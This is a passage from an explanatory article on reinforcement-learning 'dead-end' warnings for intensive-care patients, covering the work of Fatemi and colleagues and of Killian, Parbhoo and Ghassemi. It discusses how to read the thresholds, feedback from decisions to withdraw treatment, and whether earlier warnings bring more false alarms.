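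The thresholds also show that the values can't be read entirely as probabilities. In theory a dead end has a value of −1, but the red flag starts at −0.25, which would mean a 25% risk of death with the best care. The researchers chose thresholds that separated patients who died from survivors. They also oversampled the final moments of patients who died when training the networks, which makes death look more likely. They warn that even a red flag doesn't prove that a patient can't be saved.

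A more troubling problem is that a condition can look like a dead end because doctors decided to stop treatment. The study counts a patient as dead from the last record before an expected death, including when the patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support. If doctors usually stop treating patients in a certain condition, hardly any of them will survive in the records, and the program will classify the condition as hopeless. A hospital that acted on the program's flags would then produce more records that seemed to confirm them. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the method on its own to deny treatment.

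They also found that doctors' treatments often had lower values than the five best-rated ones, and they suggest that treatment may have contributed to some patients reaching dead ends. Doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply just before the first flag, which fits that explanation but fits equally well with doctors raising doses because they could see a patient getting worse. Survivors and patients who later died had similar scores until the first flag, but doctors also act on signs that the scores don't include.

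### Earlier warnings

Warnings are more useful when doctors still have time to act. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) estimate the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average, and raise a flag based on the worst part of that range. With α set to 10%, for example, they use the average of the worst 10% of returns. They report flags that came 10 hours earlier on average and detected 20% more.

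The return can only be −1 or 0, so if a patient's risk of death is 5%, half of the worst 10% of outcomes are deaths and the value is −0.5. If the risk is 10% or more, all of them are deaths and the value is −1. With perfectly accurate estimates, using only the worst 10% would therefore multiply every risk by ten, up to a maximum of 1. A designer could then get the same flags from the original method by making its thresholds ten times as sensitive.

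Real estimates aren't perfect, and Killian and colleagues also add the caution term from conservative Q-learning, so their networks may separate patients better than the older ones did. But making any alarm more sensitive will make it sound earlier, so warning 10 hours earlier is an improvement only to the extent that false alarms stay equally rare. The researchers present α as a setting that users can adjust to their tolerance for risk, which means deciding how many needless alarms a ward should accept for one earlier warning.
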